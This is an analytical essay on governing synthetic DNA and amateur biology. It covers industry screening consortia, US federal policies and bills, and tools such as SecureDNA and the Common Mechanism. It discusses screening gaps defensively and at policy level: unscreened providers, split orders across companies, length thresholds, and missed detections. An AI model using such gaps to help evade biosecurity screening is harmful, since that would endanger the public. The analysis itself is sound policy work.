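Amateur biologists have built their own system of oversight. The first community laboratory opened in Brooklyn in 2010, and by the end of the decade there were nearly 100 community sites worldwide. In 2011 leaders of the movement, known as DIYbio, met in Europe and the United States to write codes of ethics that call for safe practices, openness and peaceful purposes. At Genspace, in Brooklyn, the directors assess each new member and project for safety, and consult a committee of professors and biosafety officers when a project is beyond their expertise. Directors of most community laboratories also approve the materials that people bring in and take out. Amateurs in groups without a committee have been able to put questions to professional biosafety experts through an online service.

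Kuiken attributes this diligence to members knowing that one person's mistake will affect everyone. That gives them a reason to watch out for each other and to speak up about things that no form mentions, such as something odd about a newcomer's project, which is harder to catch with a form than whether an organism is on a list. iGEM tries to teach the same habit by requiring any team that wants a gold medal for this part of the competition to show how conversations with people outside the laboratory changed its project.

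But scientists can overlook security risks even in a culture of responsibility. In 2011 Dutch and American researchers made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. One of the lead scientists on the Dutch team had earlier been part of a group that supported the drafting of a national biosecurity code of conduct. Yet serious discussion of security began only after *Science* and *Nature* had delayed publishing the results. Leading scientists who knew the code had not treated their own experiment as the kind of research it was meant to cover.

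Funding is perhaps as serious a problem. Kuiken notes that the online advice service needed liability insurance, which is hard to get without dedicated funding. Training programmes for amateur laboratories depended on a philanthropic grant. Unlike a regulator, which has a budget, a voluntary culture often depends on the spare time of a few committed people.

### Checks in a row and checks side by side

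Advocates also say that distributed governance is robust because no single failure can disable the whole system. That depends on how the checks are arranged. In a hypothetical example, three independent checks each miss 5% of dangerous orders. If a dangerous order has to pass all three, it gets through with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If three providers each use one of the checks and an attacker can try them all, the probability that at least one provider misses the order is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 14%, nearly three times the 5% for a single provider with a single check.

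A university scientist's work is usually checked by colleagues, a biosafety committee, a funder and then the company supplying the DNA, so if one overlooks a problem, another may catch it. Someone with no institution who orders DNA from home may be checked only by the company, and can choose which company to use. The claim that distributed governance is robust therefore holds best for people who belong to institutions, who are probably not the people biosecurity experts worry about most. Refused orders could help expose an attacker, but only if the companies report them.

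### The International Gene Synthesis Consortium

DNA synthesis is the best test of these arguments because companies began regulating themselves before any government told them how. Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009. They put their combined share of the world's gene synthesis capacity at about 80% in IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. An agreement among five companies was therefore enough to cover most of the market, which a regulator in a single country could not easily have done.

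Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) reports that another trade group, the International Association Synthetic Biology, completed its own code the same year. This might have been a natural experiment of the kind Evans and colleagues want, but the two codes produced less variety than one might hope. According to Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, GENEART and Blue Heron said their existing practices differed little from the rival code.

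Under the IGSC's five-part protocol, as EBRC describes it, members agree to screen sequences, screen customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and comply with the law. They compare each order with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and with public reference databases. They also promise to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and companies doing legitimate research. Although the scheme is private, it depends on governments to identify dangerous organisms, because the consortium's database combines American and European control lists with those of the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls.

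The consortium has revised its protocol slowly. *Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis* describes the first revision, which came eight years after the consortium's founding, as mostly minor edits. The exception was a promise not to make any sequence whose best match is variola, the virus that causes smallpox. IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018) presented the new version partly as a way for companies to meet the health department's guidance. Another version followed in 2024. iGEM changes its rules every year, which shows that private bodies can adapt quickly, though they don't always do so.

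Enforcement is the weakest part. A company must show that it can screen before it joins, and the consortium helps applicants build their systems. EBRC reports that the consortium requires no retesting after that and relies on members to keep their commitments. Expulsion is the harshest penalty a voluntary group can impose, and where the law doesn't require screening, an expelled company can keep selling DNA. Disqualification works for iGEM because students want to take part. Whether expulsion would hurt a DNA company depends on how many of its customers care about membership.

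The consortium has nonetheless grown, reaching 23 members by 2022. According to IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives*, gene synthesis companies can join as voting members, and smaller companies, non-profits and academic institutions can become associates. Scientists who design proteins with AI have since made their own voluntary commitments.

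### Writing the list that governments didn't

Under the protocol, companies had to decide whether a particular stretch of DNA was controlled, which was difficult because control lists name organisms and toxins, not sequences. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* finds the official definitions vague enough to leave much of that decision to the provider. A cautious company may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, which may itself learn later that the authorities disagree with its decisions.

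The obvious remedy is for a government to publish a list of sequences. An American advisory board recommended something similar in 2006, and the leaders of Twist Bioscience called for a detailed database in 2021. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* finds that no government has built the capacity to produce and maintain one. British guidance asks academics, companies and think tanks to do it instead. This history counts against expecting central authorities to supply the expertise.

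*Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues, 2024) describes an IGSC working group's prototype set of sequences for measuring how accurately companies screen. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which also includes policymakers, grew out of this group. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) reports that its researchers ran 1.1 million sequences through four independent screening tools and sorted the results by a simple rule. Some of the sequences come from controlled pathogens and toxins, and others from harmless relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA.

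| Category | Verdicts of the four tools |
|---|---|
| Flag | At least one tool flags the sequence and none clears it |
| No flag | At least two tools clear it and none flags it |
| Disputed | At least one tool flags it and at least one clears it |
| Optional flag | No tool flags it and at most one clears it |

The tools agreed on whether to flag a sequence in 80.5% of cases, but the harmless relatives raised that figure because they were easy to classify. Among sequences from the controlled pathogens and toxins themselves, the tools agreed on 52.8%. Most of the rest were cases where too little is known about the gene, and only 8.5% were real disagreements. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among four tools doesn't prove that they are right.

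Scientists then worked to resolve the disagreements. Any member can point out a gap and propose a change to the written criteria, citing the scientific literature. Once the serious objections seem to be answered, the moderators give a week's notice and then hold a week-long poll. This method comes from the engineers who set internet standards. So far the new criteria have cut the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% among controlled viruses and by 10.7% overall. According to a March 2026 commentary on *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, the consortium had released its first standards, for viruses with pandemic potential and for regulated toxins, by September 2025. Voluntary third-party testing became available the next month.

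Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, who wrote the 2025 paper and have led the consortium, give several reasons for industry to take the lead. Synthesis companies operate across borders, while each government regulates only its own territory. Security officials also find it easier to call a sequence dangerous than to declare one safe, whereas companies have a reason to identify the safe ones because every unnecessary flag costs them money. The same incentive could tempt companies to clear too many sequences, so Beal and Alexanian would have government officials review the results. Openly classifying some sequences as disputed lets regulators enforce the clear cases without waiting for the hard ones, and companies needn't fear fines over sequences on which responsible experts disagree.

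The consortium's finances are less reassuring. In a 2026 funding appeal, SBRC said it had more than 30 member organisations and had briefed American, British, Canadian and European officials, but had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Its staff for the rest of 2026 were one full-time and one part-time moderator and two research fellows. It sought between $162,500 and $539,800 for 2027, with the larger sum needed to have technical standards ready for compulsory screening by the middle of that year. These amounts are tiny compared with any government's biosecurity budget. If regulators come to rely on the standard, a funding gap at one small non-profit could affect every company that uses it, creating the kind of single point of failure that distributed governance is meant to avoid.

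### The companies that never join

The main objection to distributed governance is that a voluntary group can't bind anyone outside it. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that participation must become mandatory and that screening must get better at recognising sequences redesigned by AI. The founders of the IGSC had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, and the other 20% or so belonged to companies that had made no commitment. Scientific norms have the same limit. In 2018 a researcher in China announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited, despite broad international agreement among scientists to hold off.

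Defenders reply that voluntary practice came first and made the law possible. Companies showed that they could screen orders and stay in business, and they developed the tools and most of the detailed standards. Franz therefore wants lawmakers to codify existing good practice and sees no need for a new framework. A legislature that had tried to require screening in 2002 would have had to guess how much it would cost, what to look for, and how often the software would be wrong.

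The history only partly supports this reply, because governments and companies have influenced each other. American officials drafted their first guidance in the year the consortium began, and the companies later revised their protocol with that guidance in mind. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening* states that the consortium's guidelines comply by design with Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI. Companies screen partly to avoid harsh regulation, so nobody can say how carefully they would have screened if they had been sure that no government would ever take an interest.

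Beal and Alexanian have faith in industry, but they don't think voluntary adoption will reach every company. They expect enthusiasts to adopt the screening standards first, followed by companies that see a commercial advantage in certification. Those companies will then want the law to bind their competitors too. Others will comply once a credible law exists. They think the last few will screen or leave the market only after a government has fined some companies or cancelled their licences.

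## Government sets the duty and others do the screening

Beal and Alexanian would leave the standards to industry but have government impose the fines. Gillum and colleagues would combine a national agency with guidance for most research. Both proposals come close to a mixed arrangement in which government requires screening and outside bodies carry it out.

Only a government can compel an unwilling company to screen orders or punish it for failing to. But companies already have the software, the customer accounts and the staff who follow up on odd orders, all of which a government would have to duplicate if it built its own screening service. The United States adopted a mixed arrangement for federally funded research in November 2026, and a broader proposal has been before Congress since January of that year.

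### Leadership from the top, oversight in the laboratory

David Gillum, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for a national agency, has worked in biosafety for more than 30 years. In his 2025 essay "Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he calls for "leadership and coordination from the top of the federal government" and flexible oversight that lasts as long as the research.

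His main complaint is about checklists that officials apply once, when a scientist proposes a project. A reviewer with a checklist would immediately stop a project involving anthrax but would pass a mundane study of *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. Yet a routine step in the *E. coli* study can give the bacterium a trait associated with greater virulence. No reviewer could have seen this in the proposal because nobody had planned it, and a junior scientist without the right training might not realise that anything was wrong.

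Gillum would have someone review a project before it starts, while it is under way, and before the results are released. Biosafety staff at the institution would do much of this, working with researchers more than policing them. A National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency would supply what a single university can't: shared definitions, common review criteria, training, and an anonymous national system for reporting accidents and near misses.

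He contrasts this with two recent federal efforts. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, banned "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. In Gillum's view, the order left the key terms undefined. He reports that some researchers have since abandoned promising work or taken it abroad, and that others write vague grant proposals to avoid review. The Risky Research Review Act, a 2025 bill, would create a central board to review high-risk projects in advance. Only one of the board's nine reviewers would have a background in biosafety.

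The *E. coli* example makes a good case for oversight during the research. Gillum's account of the agency is less convincing. He wants it to serve "not as an enforcer but as an enabler", but his models are aviation, nuclear power and drug trials, where regulators can ground an aircraft, shut a reactor or refuse a drug. People in those industries may cooperate with inspectors partly because the inspectors have that power. Reviewing every project three times would also require many more biosafety professionals, and Gillum says the existing ones are ageing and institutions aren't replacing them.

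Federal policy has since moved in both of the directions he describes. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) describes a government-wide policy of July 2026 that prohibits federal funding for research it classes as dangerous gain-of-function work and requires review, certification, monitoring and reporting. A month later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed something closer to Gillum's approach. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy to replace the nearly 50-year-old NIH Guidelines. The new rules would cover all biohazards, remove paperwork for low-risk research and strengthen institutions' biosafety committees.

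### The 2024 framework and the provider's word

For DNA synthesis, officials have worked out a mixed arrangement in much more detail. Their first version relied largely on trust. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)'s *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) aimed to encourage screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Scientists with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed the framework.

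A buyer could find out whether a company did so by looking for a statement on its website or asking the company for one (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). The Department of Energy's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Framework* (2024) applied the same rule to the department's grants, accepting either a public statement or one that the company sent to the grants officer. Grant recipients had to pass the requirement on to any subrecipients.

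Under the framework, providers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order. They could choose commercial, open-source or in-house software, but were to apply NIST standards where these existed. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, makers of benchtop synthesizers had to assess both the individual buyer and the buyer's institution, for instance through verified user accounts.

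The weak point was verification. A provider with poor screening could post the same statement as one with excellent screening, and a biologist buying a gene had no way to tell them apart. The provider with poor screening was not necessarily lying. A company can mistakenly believe that its software works, and it may never discover the error if nobody places a dangerous order.

A red-team test can expose a problem that the provider doesn't know about. Suppose a provider misses one dangerous order in five. If testers place ten trial orders, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the provider misses only one in fifty, ten orders have about an 18% chance of revealing the problem, and testers would need 114 orders for a 90% chance. A few tests are therefore enough to identify bad screening, but confirming that screening is very good takes many more.

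By mid-2025, both industry and the White House wanted firmer screening rules. The May executive order directed the science office to add enforcement mechanisms to the framework, as Franz notes. A month later, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), from the engineering biologists' consortium EBRC, recommended that grant recipients buy only from providers that had passed a third-party assessment of their basic sequence screening.

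### An order under the policy of November 2026

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the executive order's deadline. Officials also call it NSTM-6. It applies to recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding and takes full effect in October 2027. It would therefore cover the vaccine laboratory that needs the gene for one viral protein, assuming that the laboratory has a federal grant.

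The laboratory first has to choose a company from a public list of "Adherent Suppliers" and can no longer rely on a statement on the company's website. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, explains that the Department of Health and Human Services will maintain this list in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.

The supplier then verifies the customer and submits the sequence to a screener, a body that checks orders and that NIST has tested against its standards. This applies to every order of 50 or more nucleotides, and the laboratory's gene is well above that threshold. CITI Program says that providers, manufacturers and outside vendors may satisfy the requirements individually or jointly, so the supplier can also be the screener, or a small supplier can hire a specialist.

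The screener compares the sequence with known sequences of concern. NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it, according to NTI. If the gene matches, the screener reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier follows up with the customer and also reports the order if it can't resolve the concern. The 2024 framework asked only suppliers to report, and only suspicious orders. Since a match is weak evidence of bad intent, many of the new reports will presumably concern legitimate research like this laboratory's. How useful they are to investigators will depend on the reporting procedures, which NIST has not yet standardised.

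Whatever the outcome, the supplier has to keep its screening records and its exchanges with the customer for at least eight years, in case investigators need them.

If the laboratory buys a benchtop synthesizer instead, the machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Limited offline use is possible under conditions NIST has verified. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines but didn't require this lock. The new requirement applies only to new machines, and laboratories already own many older ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer to buy back or exchange these older machines but doesn't require it.

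NIST will also run red-team tests on both screeners and suppliers. The penalties apply mainly to buyers. The policy ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a university that accepts federal money while breaking the purchasing rule risks a fraud case. It may also lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

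Penalties this large can be hard to impose. A funding agency might hesitate to cut off a university's medical research because one laboratory bought a gene from a company that isn't on the list, and a penalty that nobody expects the agency to impose has little effect. But universities are cautious about federal money, and many will probably take the simplest precaution and block all purchases from unlisted companies. The rule would then work without anyone imposing the maximum penalty.

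Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting, reports that Drew Endy considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, but he finds some of the wording vague and doubts that the length threshold would stop a determined attacker. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

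Endy worries most about NIST, which has a great deal to do in a short time and no guaranteed funding. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and almost everything else depends on those duties. Screeners can't be verified until there are standards, and suppliers can't qualify for the list without verified screeners.

### The Cotton-Klobuchar bill

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a broader bill, S. 3741, on January 29, 2026. This bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would regulate sellers directly instead of through their customers' grants. It would cover anyone who makes synthetic nucleic acids and sells them to people in the United States, and anyone who makes, distributes or resells synthesis machines for buyers there. It would apply regardless of where the seller is based or whether the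 buyer has federal funding.

The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to write the regulations and would have to review them at least every two years. Providers would have to screen sequences and customers. They would also need a confidential way to submit information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared mechanism, which would look for related orders at other companies. The mechanism resembles the clearinghouse George Church proposed in 2004. Under the bill, either the Secretary or an independent organisation could run the mechanism.

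The Secretary would set the list of sequences of concern after consulting other agencies, companies and academics. Members of the public could recommend changes. Because that process could be slow, the bill adds an expedited procedure for provisionally adding sequences to the list. Suggested sources for these additions include software that scans the scientific literature, reports from companies and submissions from other agencies. For example, if a laboratory published evidence that an obscure gene made a virus more dangerous, the software could find the paper and the gene could go on the list before a full review.

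A fast procedure will sometimes add harmless sequences, and companies would then have to investigate orders for them. The bill has no equally fast way to remove a sequence, but it does reduce the burden in other ways. Commerce would have to consult experts regularly about exemptions, and clearly harmless products would need no customer screening. Universities and other institutions with good records could get a quicker review. Providers that couldn't interpret a screening result could ask the government for help, which they have needed for years.

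Commerce would set up audits to check compliance, including red-team tests at random intervals, because a company that knows when a test is coming can be unusually careful that week. A company that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification. The enforcement clause still needs editing because it refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist.

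The Attorney General could sue individuals who violate the rules for up to $500,000, and companies or other organisations for up to $750,000. It is unclear whether those limits apply to each unlawful order or to a whole case. This matters because, in the invented example of 50 providers, a company that stopped screening gained $1.9 million a year, so a single $750,000 penalty wouldn't deter it even if it were certain. A small company using free software would save far less by skipping screening, so the penalty would be more likely to deter it. A court could also order a company to stop violating the rules, and a company out of compliance couldn't sell to anyone who receives federal funds. For a large provider, losing those customers might well be worse than the fine.

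The rest of the bill is about governance more generally. NIST would have a year to create a "biotechnology governance sandbox", where officials and outside experts could test safeguards and different levels and methods of oversight before the government adopted them widely. It would report every year on which ones looked promising. This is close to the 2020 proposal by Evans and colleagues to treat each set of rules as an experiment.

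The director of the White House science office would meanwhile have 90 days to review all federal oversight of biosafety and biosecurity and write a plan for improving it. The director would have to consider which powers to combine and whether that required a new agency. Ninety days after finishing the plan, the director would have to begin carrying it out. Officials could therefore start reorganising the agencies six months after the bill became law, but the sandbox might not open for another six months, so its findings could influence only the later steps.

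*Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) quotes Cotton's press release, which promises a "flexible and agile approach to biosecurity". The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a comprehensive strategy. That may be why Cotton and Klobuchar ask for a screening law now but only a plan for consolidation, which leaves Gillum's agency as a possible outcome.

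### The bills in the House

A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31. According to *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), from the legislation-tracking website PolicySoup, the bill aims to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, while S. 3741 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Neither bill has become law.

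NTI sees strengths in each and wants the sponsors to merge them. Its preferred version would keep much of S. 3741, including the one-year deadline for Commerce and the two-year reviews. It would also cover sales to foreign customers, while S. 3741 would not cover an American provider that sold only abroad. NIST would test and verify the screeners, as it will under NSTM-6, and its tests would include AI-designed sequences.

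The open letter of June 2026 asked Congress to act in its current session, but the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. NTI is already aiming for a law early in the next Congress, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their legislation.

NSTM-6 reduces the pressure for a law but is easier to undo than one. A future president can revise it, much as President Trump ordered the replacement of President Biden's framework barely a year after its release. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned of this "policy whiplash", which discourages companies from investing in screening because the rule that makes it worthwhile might not last.

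A less demanding bill, H.R. 3029, has advanced further than either of these and passed the House. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards. The bill would create a consortium of companies, academics and non-profits to agree on priorities and good practice. BillTrack50 reports that it authorises $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031 and that it reached the Senate in July 2026. The bill gives NIST no power to make anyone screen, but it could help pay for the standards on which a compulsory policy depends, if Congress appropriates the money.

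### How the texts divide the four jobs

The 2024 framework, NSTM-6 and S. 3741 all leave day-to-day screening to companies or other outside bodies. They differ more in who sets the standard, who checks the work and who enforces the rules.

| Job | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Mostly central: the White House sets the duty, but providers choose their methods | Central: NIST writes the standards and maintains the list | Central: Commerce writes the rules and the list, with outside advice |
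| Running the safeguard | Distributed: each provider screens | Distributed: suppliers use verified screeners | Mostly distributed: providers screen, with a shared mechanism for related orders |
| Checking it | Distributed: providers vouch for themselves | Central: NIST verifies and runs red-team tests | Central design: Commerce sets up audits and random tests |
| Enforcing it | Central, through conditions on grants | Central, through grants and the False Claims Act | Central, through lawsuits against providers |

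NSTM-6 is more centralised than the label "mixed" suggests, because federal bodies do three of the four jobs. The clearest change from 2024 is that NIST now does the checking instead of the providers. S. 3741 would centralise the same three jobs, but it might leave more of the checking to outsiders because it requires an auditing process without specifying who the auditors would be. Commerce could use its own staff or approve private firms.

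Private firms may have a large role under either text. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding the American industry of third-party screeners and building on NIST's benchmarks, which measure what a screening system can do. Such benchmarks let companies choose how to meet the standard, so they can adopt better methods without a change in the rules.

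### Too many hands, or too much NIST

People who want a single authority can object that nobody is in charge of the whole system. Suppose a dangerous order gets through under NSTM-6. The university bought from a supplier on the official list, the supplier used a verified screener, and the screener had passed NIST's tests. The health department kept the list accurately, and the FBI received no report. Everyone can show that they followed the rules, but no one is responsible for finding out why the rules failed. Gillum makes much the same complaint about biosafety in general.

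Defenders of the mixed arrangement can reply that red-team tests are meant to find such failures before an attacker does, and that eight years of records would help investigators afterwards. They can add that a single agency would also need screening software, probably from the same companies. These are fair replies about technical failures, but they don't cover mistakes in the handover from one body to another. A better answer is S. 3741, which would give one official responsibility for screening without merging any agencies. It would put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of the screening rules and require an annual report to Congress on how they were working.

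The most serious objection from the distributed side is that NIST will be evaluating its own work. It will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test whether screeners find them. If the list omits a dangerous gene, a test based on it will too, so a screener could miss the gene and still pass. NIST's earlier comparison of screening tools was informative partly because the developers had used different definitions, which a single official definition would discourage. Hopkins also identifies a risk of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Large screening firms will know more about the software than most officials do, and could press for a standard that suits their products.

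But a legal duty needs one definition of what to screen for, or companies can't know what they will be punished for missing. If the government limited the duty to clear cases, as Beal and Alexanian suggest, screeners could still flag more, which would preserve some of the variety among them that exposes mistakes. NIST could also let outside scientists design some of its tests and include dangerous sequences that its own list leaves out.

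## Whether screening needs one shared system

Providers with a legal duty to screen could all query one shared service, each run a copy of a common tool, or buy competing products. NSTM-6 lets them choose any screener that NIST has tested.

The idea of a single platform came first. NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* describes a 2018 proposal for a universal system that companies anywhere could use to check orders and customers. One organisation could house it, or several could run it as a network. A common system would spread the cost of reviewing orders, which was taking a growing share of providers' budgets.

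The project instead produced software that each company runs on its own computers. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that a customer's sequences can be valuable intellectual property, and that providers generally promise by contract not to show them to third parties. Some providers consider these promises critical to their business. A company that has made them can't simply forward its orders to a central platform.

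### Three kinds of screener

SecureDNA, which a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, is the closest thing to a central service. It is free and uses encryption to get around the confidentiality problem. The Common Mechanism, which grew out of NTI's proposal, is a free program that companies download. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss non-profit, has hosted it since 2024. Providers can also buy a commercial product such as UltraSEQ, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security includes in its list of screening tools. UltraSEQ comes from the research organisation Battelle and has its own database of sequences of concern.

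| Question | SecureDNA | Common Mechanism | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the list? | SecureDNA's curators; the server has only a scrambled copy | Anyone who wants it, because IBBIS publishes it | The vendor |
| Who sees the order? | The customer and the provider | The customer and the provider | The customer, the provider and, if the vendor runs the check, usually the vendor |
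| How does an update arrive? | The foundation changes the central database | Each company installs the new version | The vendor supplies it to paying customers |
| Whom does an outage affect? | Potentially every user | One company | One company, or all of a vendor's customers |
| Whom does an error affect? | Every user | Every company with that version | That vendor's customers |

The Common Mechanism checks an order in three steps. It first looks for sequences known to help a listed pathogen or toxin cause harm, then applies the usual "best match" method, and finally clears genes with a known harmless function, such as those that all cells need to stay alive. Providers that want to do more can replace any of these steps with their own software or add their own databases.

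In *Continued development of Commec*, an appeal on the charitable funding site Manifund, IBBIS says Commec's July 2026 release checks a 200-letter sequence in under a second and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of engineered sequences. The program also works without an internet connection, which has attracted three makers of benchtop synthesizers. But IBBIS admits it can't guarantee that users will install updates. It has considered licence keys that expire, which would force companies to update but would also give IBBIS some of the control a central service has.

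Vendors have a financial reason to keep their products up to date, since dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. But customers may want the cheapest way to satisfy the law. IBBIS worries that commercial tools will focus on regulatory compliance and neglect more speculative risks. IBBIS competes with these vendors for users, but the public-good problem partly supports its concern. Some vendors would also gain from compulsory screening. Senator Cotton's office lists Aclid, which sells screening software, among the supporters of S. 3741.

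### How a server can check an order without reading it

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes the encryption behind SecureDNA. When the vaccine laboratory orders its gene, the provider's computer cuts the sequence into short overlapping pieces. If it then used a standard formula to turn each piece into a code, and sent only the codes to a central server for comparison with those of known hazards, the order would not be private. The pieces are so short that whoever ran the server could apply the formula to every possible piece and work out what the laboratory had ordered.

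SecureDNA therefore includes a secret number, called a key, in the calculation. The key is stored on a separate computer, called a keyserver, and neither the provider nor the database operator has it. A toy version with small numbers shows how the parts work together.

1. The provider's computer turns a piece of DNA into a number, say 5, and multiplies it by a random number, say 7. It sends the result, 35, to the keyserver.
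2. The keyserver multiplies 35 by the secret key, which is 11, and returns 385. Anyone watching the keyserver sees 35 but can't tell which piece it came from, because the 7 was random.
3. The provider's computer divides 385 by 7 to get 55, which is 5 × 11. This is the code for the piece.
4. The provider's computer sends 55 to the database, which holds codes made with the same key for every piece on the hazard list. If 55 is among them, the piece matches a hazard.
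5. The database returns a verdict (accept, alert or deny) and a signed, dated record of which version of the list it used.

In the toy version, the provider could find the key by dividing 55 by 5. The real system replaces multiplication with an operation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, so the provider gets the code without learning the key.

The operator of the database learns the order's length and perhaps that it shares some pieces with another client's order. If the order matches any entries, the operator also learns which ones. The provider can use the signed record to show after an incident that it screened the order against a current list. A company using the Common Mechanism can keep its own records, but nobody outside the company has vouched for them.

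Baum and colleagues tested a prototype on more than 67 million letters of DNA that providers in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. The system would have denied 0.41% of the sequences. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so the team counted no false alarms, although many of the denied orders presumably came from laboratories with good reasons to study dangerous viruses. The absence of false alarms isn't comparable with the Common Mechanism's error rate of under 2%, because the two teams used different test sequences.

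For those laboratories, SecureDNA offers a digital permit. A team developing a poultry vaccine, for example, could ask its biosafety officer to approve access to avian influenza sequences. Once the officer had signed the permit, the laboratory's members could order the approved DNA without a new investigation each time. The system would notify the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact of each order. The permit automates part of customer screening, but it depends on the biosafety officer's judgement, and somebody has to decide which officers to trust.

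### Outages and mistakes

With a single keyserver, a breakdown would stop screening everywhere, and anyone who stole the key could read the orders. SecureDNA instead divides the key among several keyservers. In the paper's example, any three of the five keyservers can do the calculation together without assembling the whole key.

If each keyserver is down 1% of the time, a system with only one would be down for more than three days a year. A system that needs any three of five stops only when at least three are down at once. If the failures are independent, this happens about 0.001% of the time, or five minutes a year. Requiring all five would make the key harder to steal, but screening would then stop almost 5% of the time. The five-minute figure is optimistic, because keyservers that share a host or a software fault can fail together, and screening also needs the database to be working.

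Even a longer outage need not seriously disrupt a company that takes days to make a gene, since it can finish screening any time before it ships the order. An outage matters more for a benchtop synthesizer, which may have to sit idle until the connection returns.

SecureDNA is also more centralised than its network of keyservers makes it look. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025) describes the foundation as the single root of trust. The foundation generates the key, issues the certificates that identify users, and releases the software. A serious mistake by the foundation might therefore bring the system down, which no single keyserver can do.

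The Common Mechanism has no central server that could fail, but it could decline for lack of money. IBBIS appealed for at least $206,000 to fund another year's work and said that without new funding the project would go into maintenance mode in November 2026. Companies could keep using the program after that, but it would slowly become outdated as the science advanced.

A central service is best at correcting errors. If the list omits a hazard, SecureDNA can add it to the database and every later query will check for it, while the makers of a downloaded tool have to wait for each company to install the fix. A central service can also spread a new error as quickly. If a curator mistakenly added a common harmless gene, providers everywhere would start getting denials for routine orders. They would probably notice within hours because customers complain about denied orders, whereas nobody complains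 about a hazard missing from the list.

### Related orders at different companies

Each of these tools can judge a single order, but a tool that has only one company's orders can't detect related orders the same customer has placed elsewhere. A pharmacist has a similar problem with a patient who fills prescriptions at five pharmacies, since each sale may look reasonable to someone who can't see the other four. ARI (2026) uses the term "split orders" for parts of a pathogen that someone orders separately from different providers. Better software at each company can't supply the missing information, which is in another company's files.

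The shared mechanism in S. 3741, the U.S. Senate bill, is meant to bring this information together while preserving privacy. Companies would report only orders for "potential sequences of concern", and customer information would be protected from public records requests where an existing exemption applies. The bill doesn't specify what technology to use.

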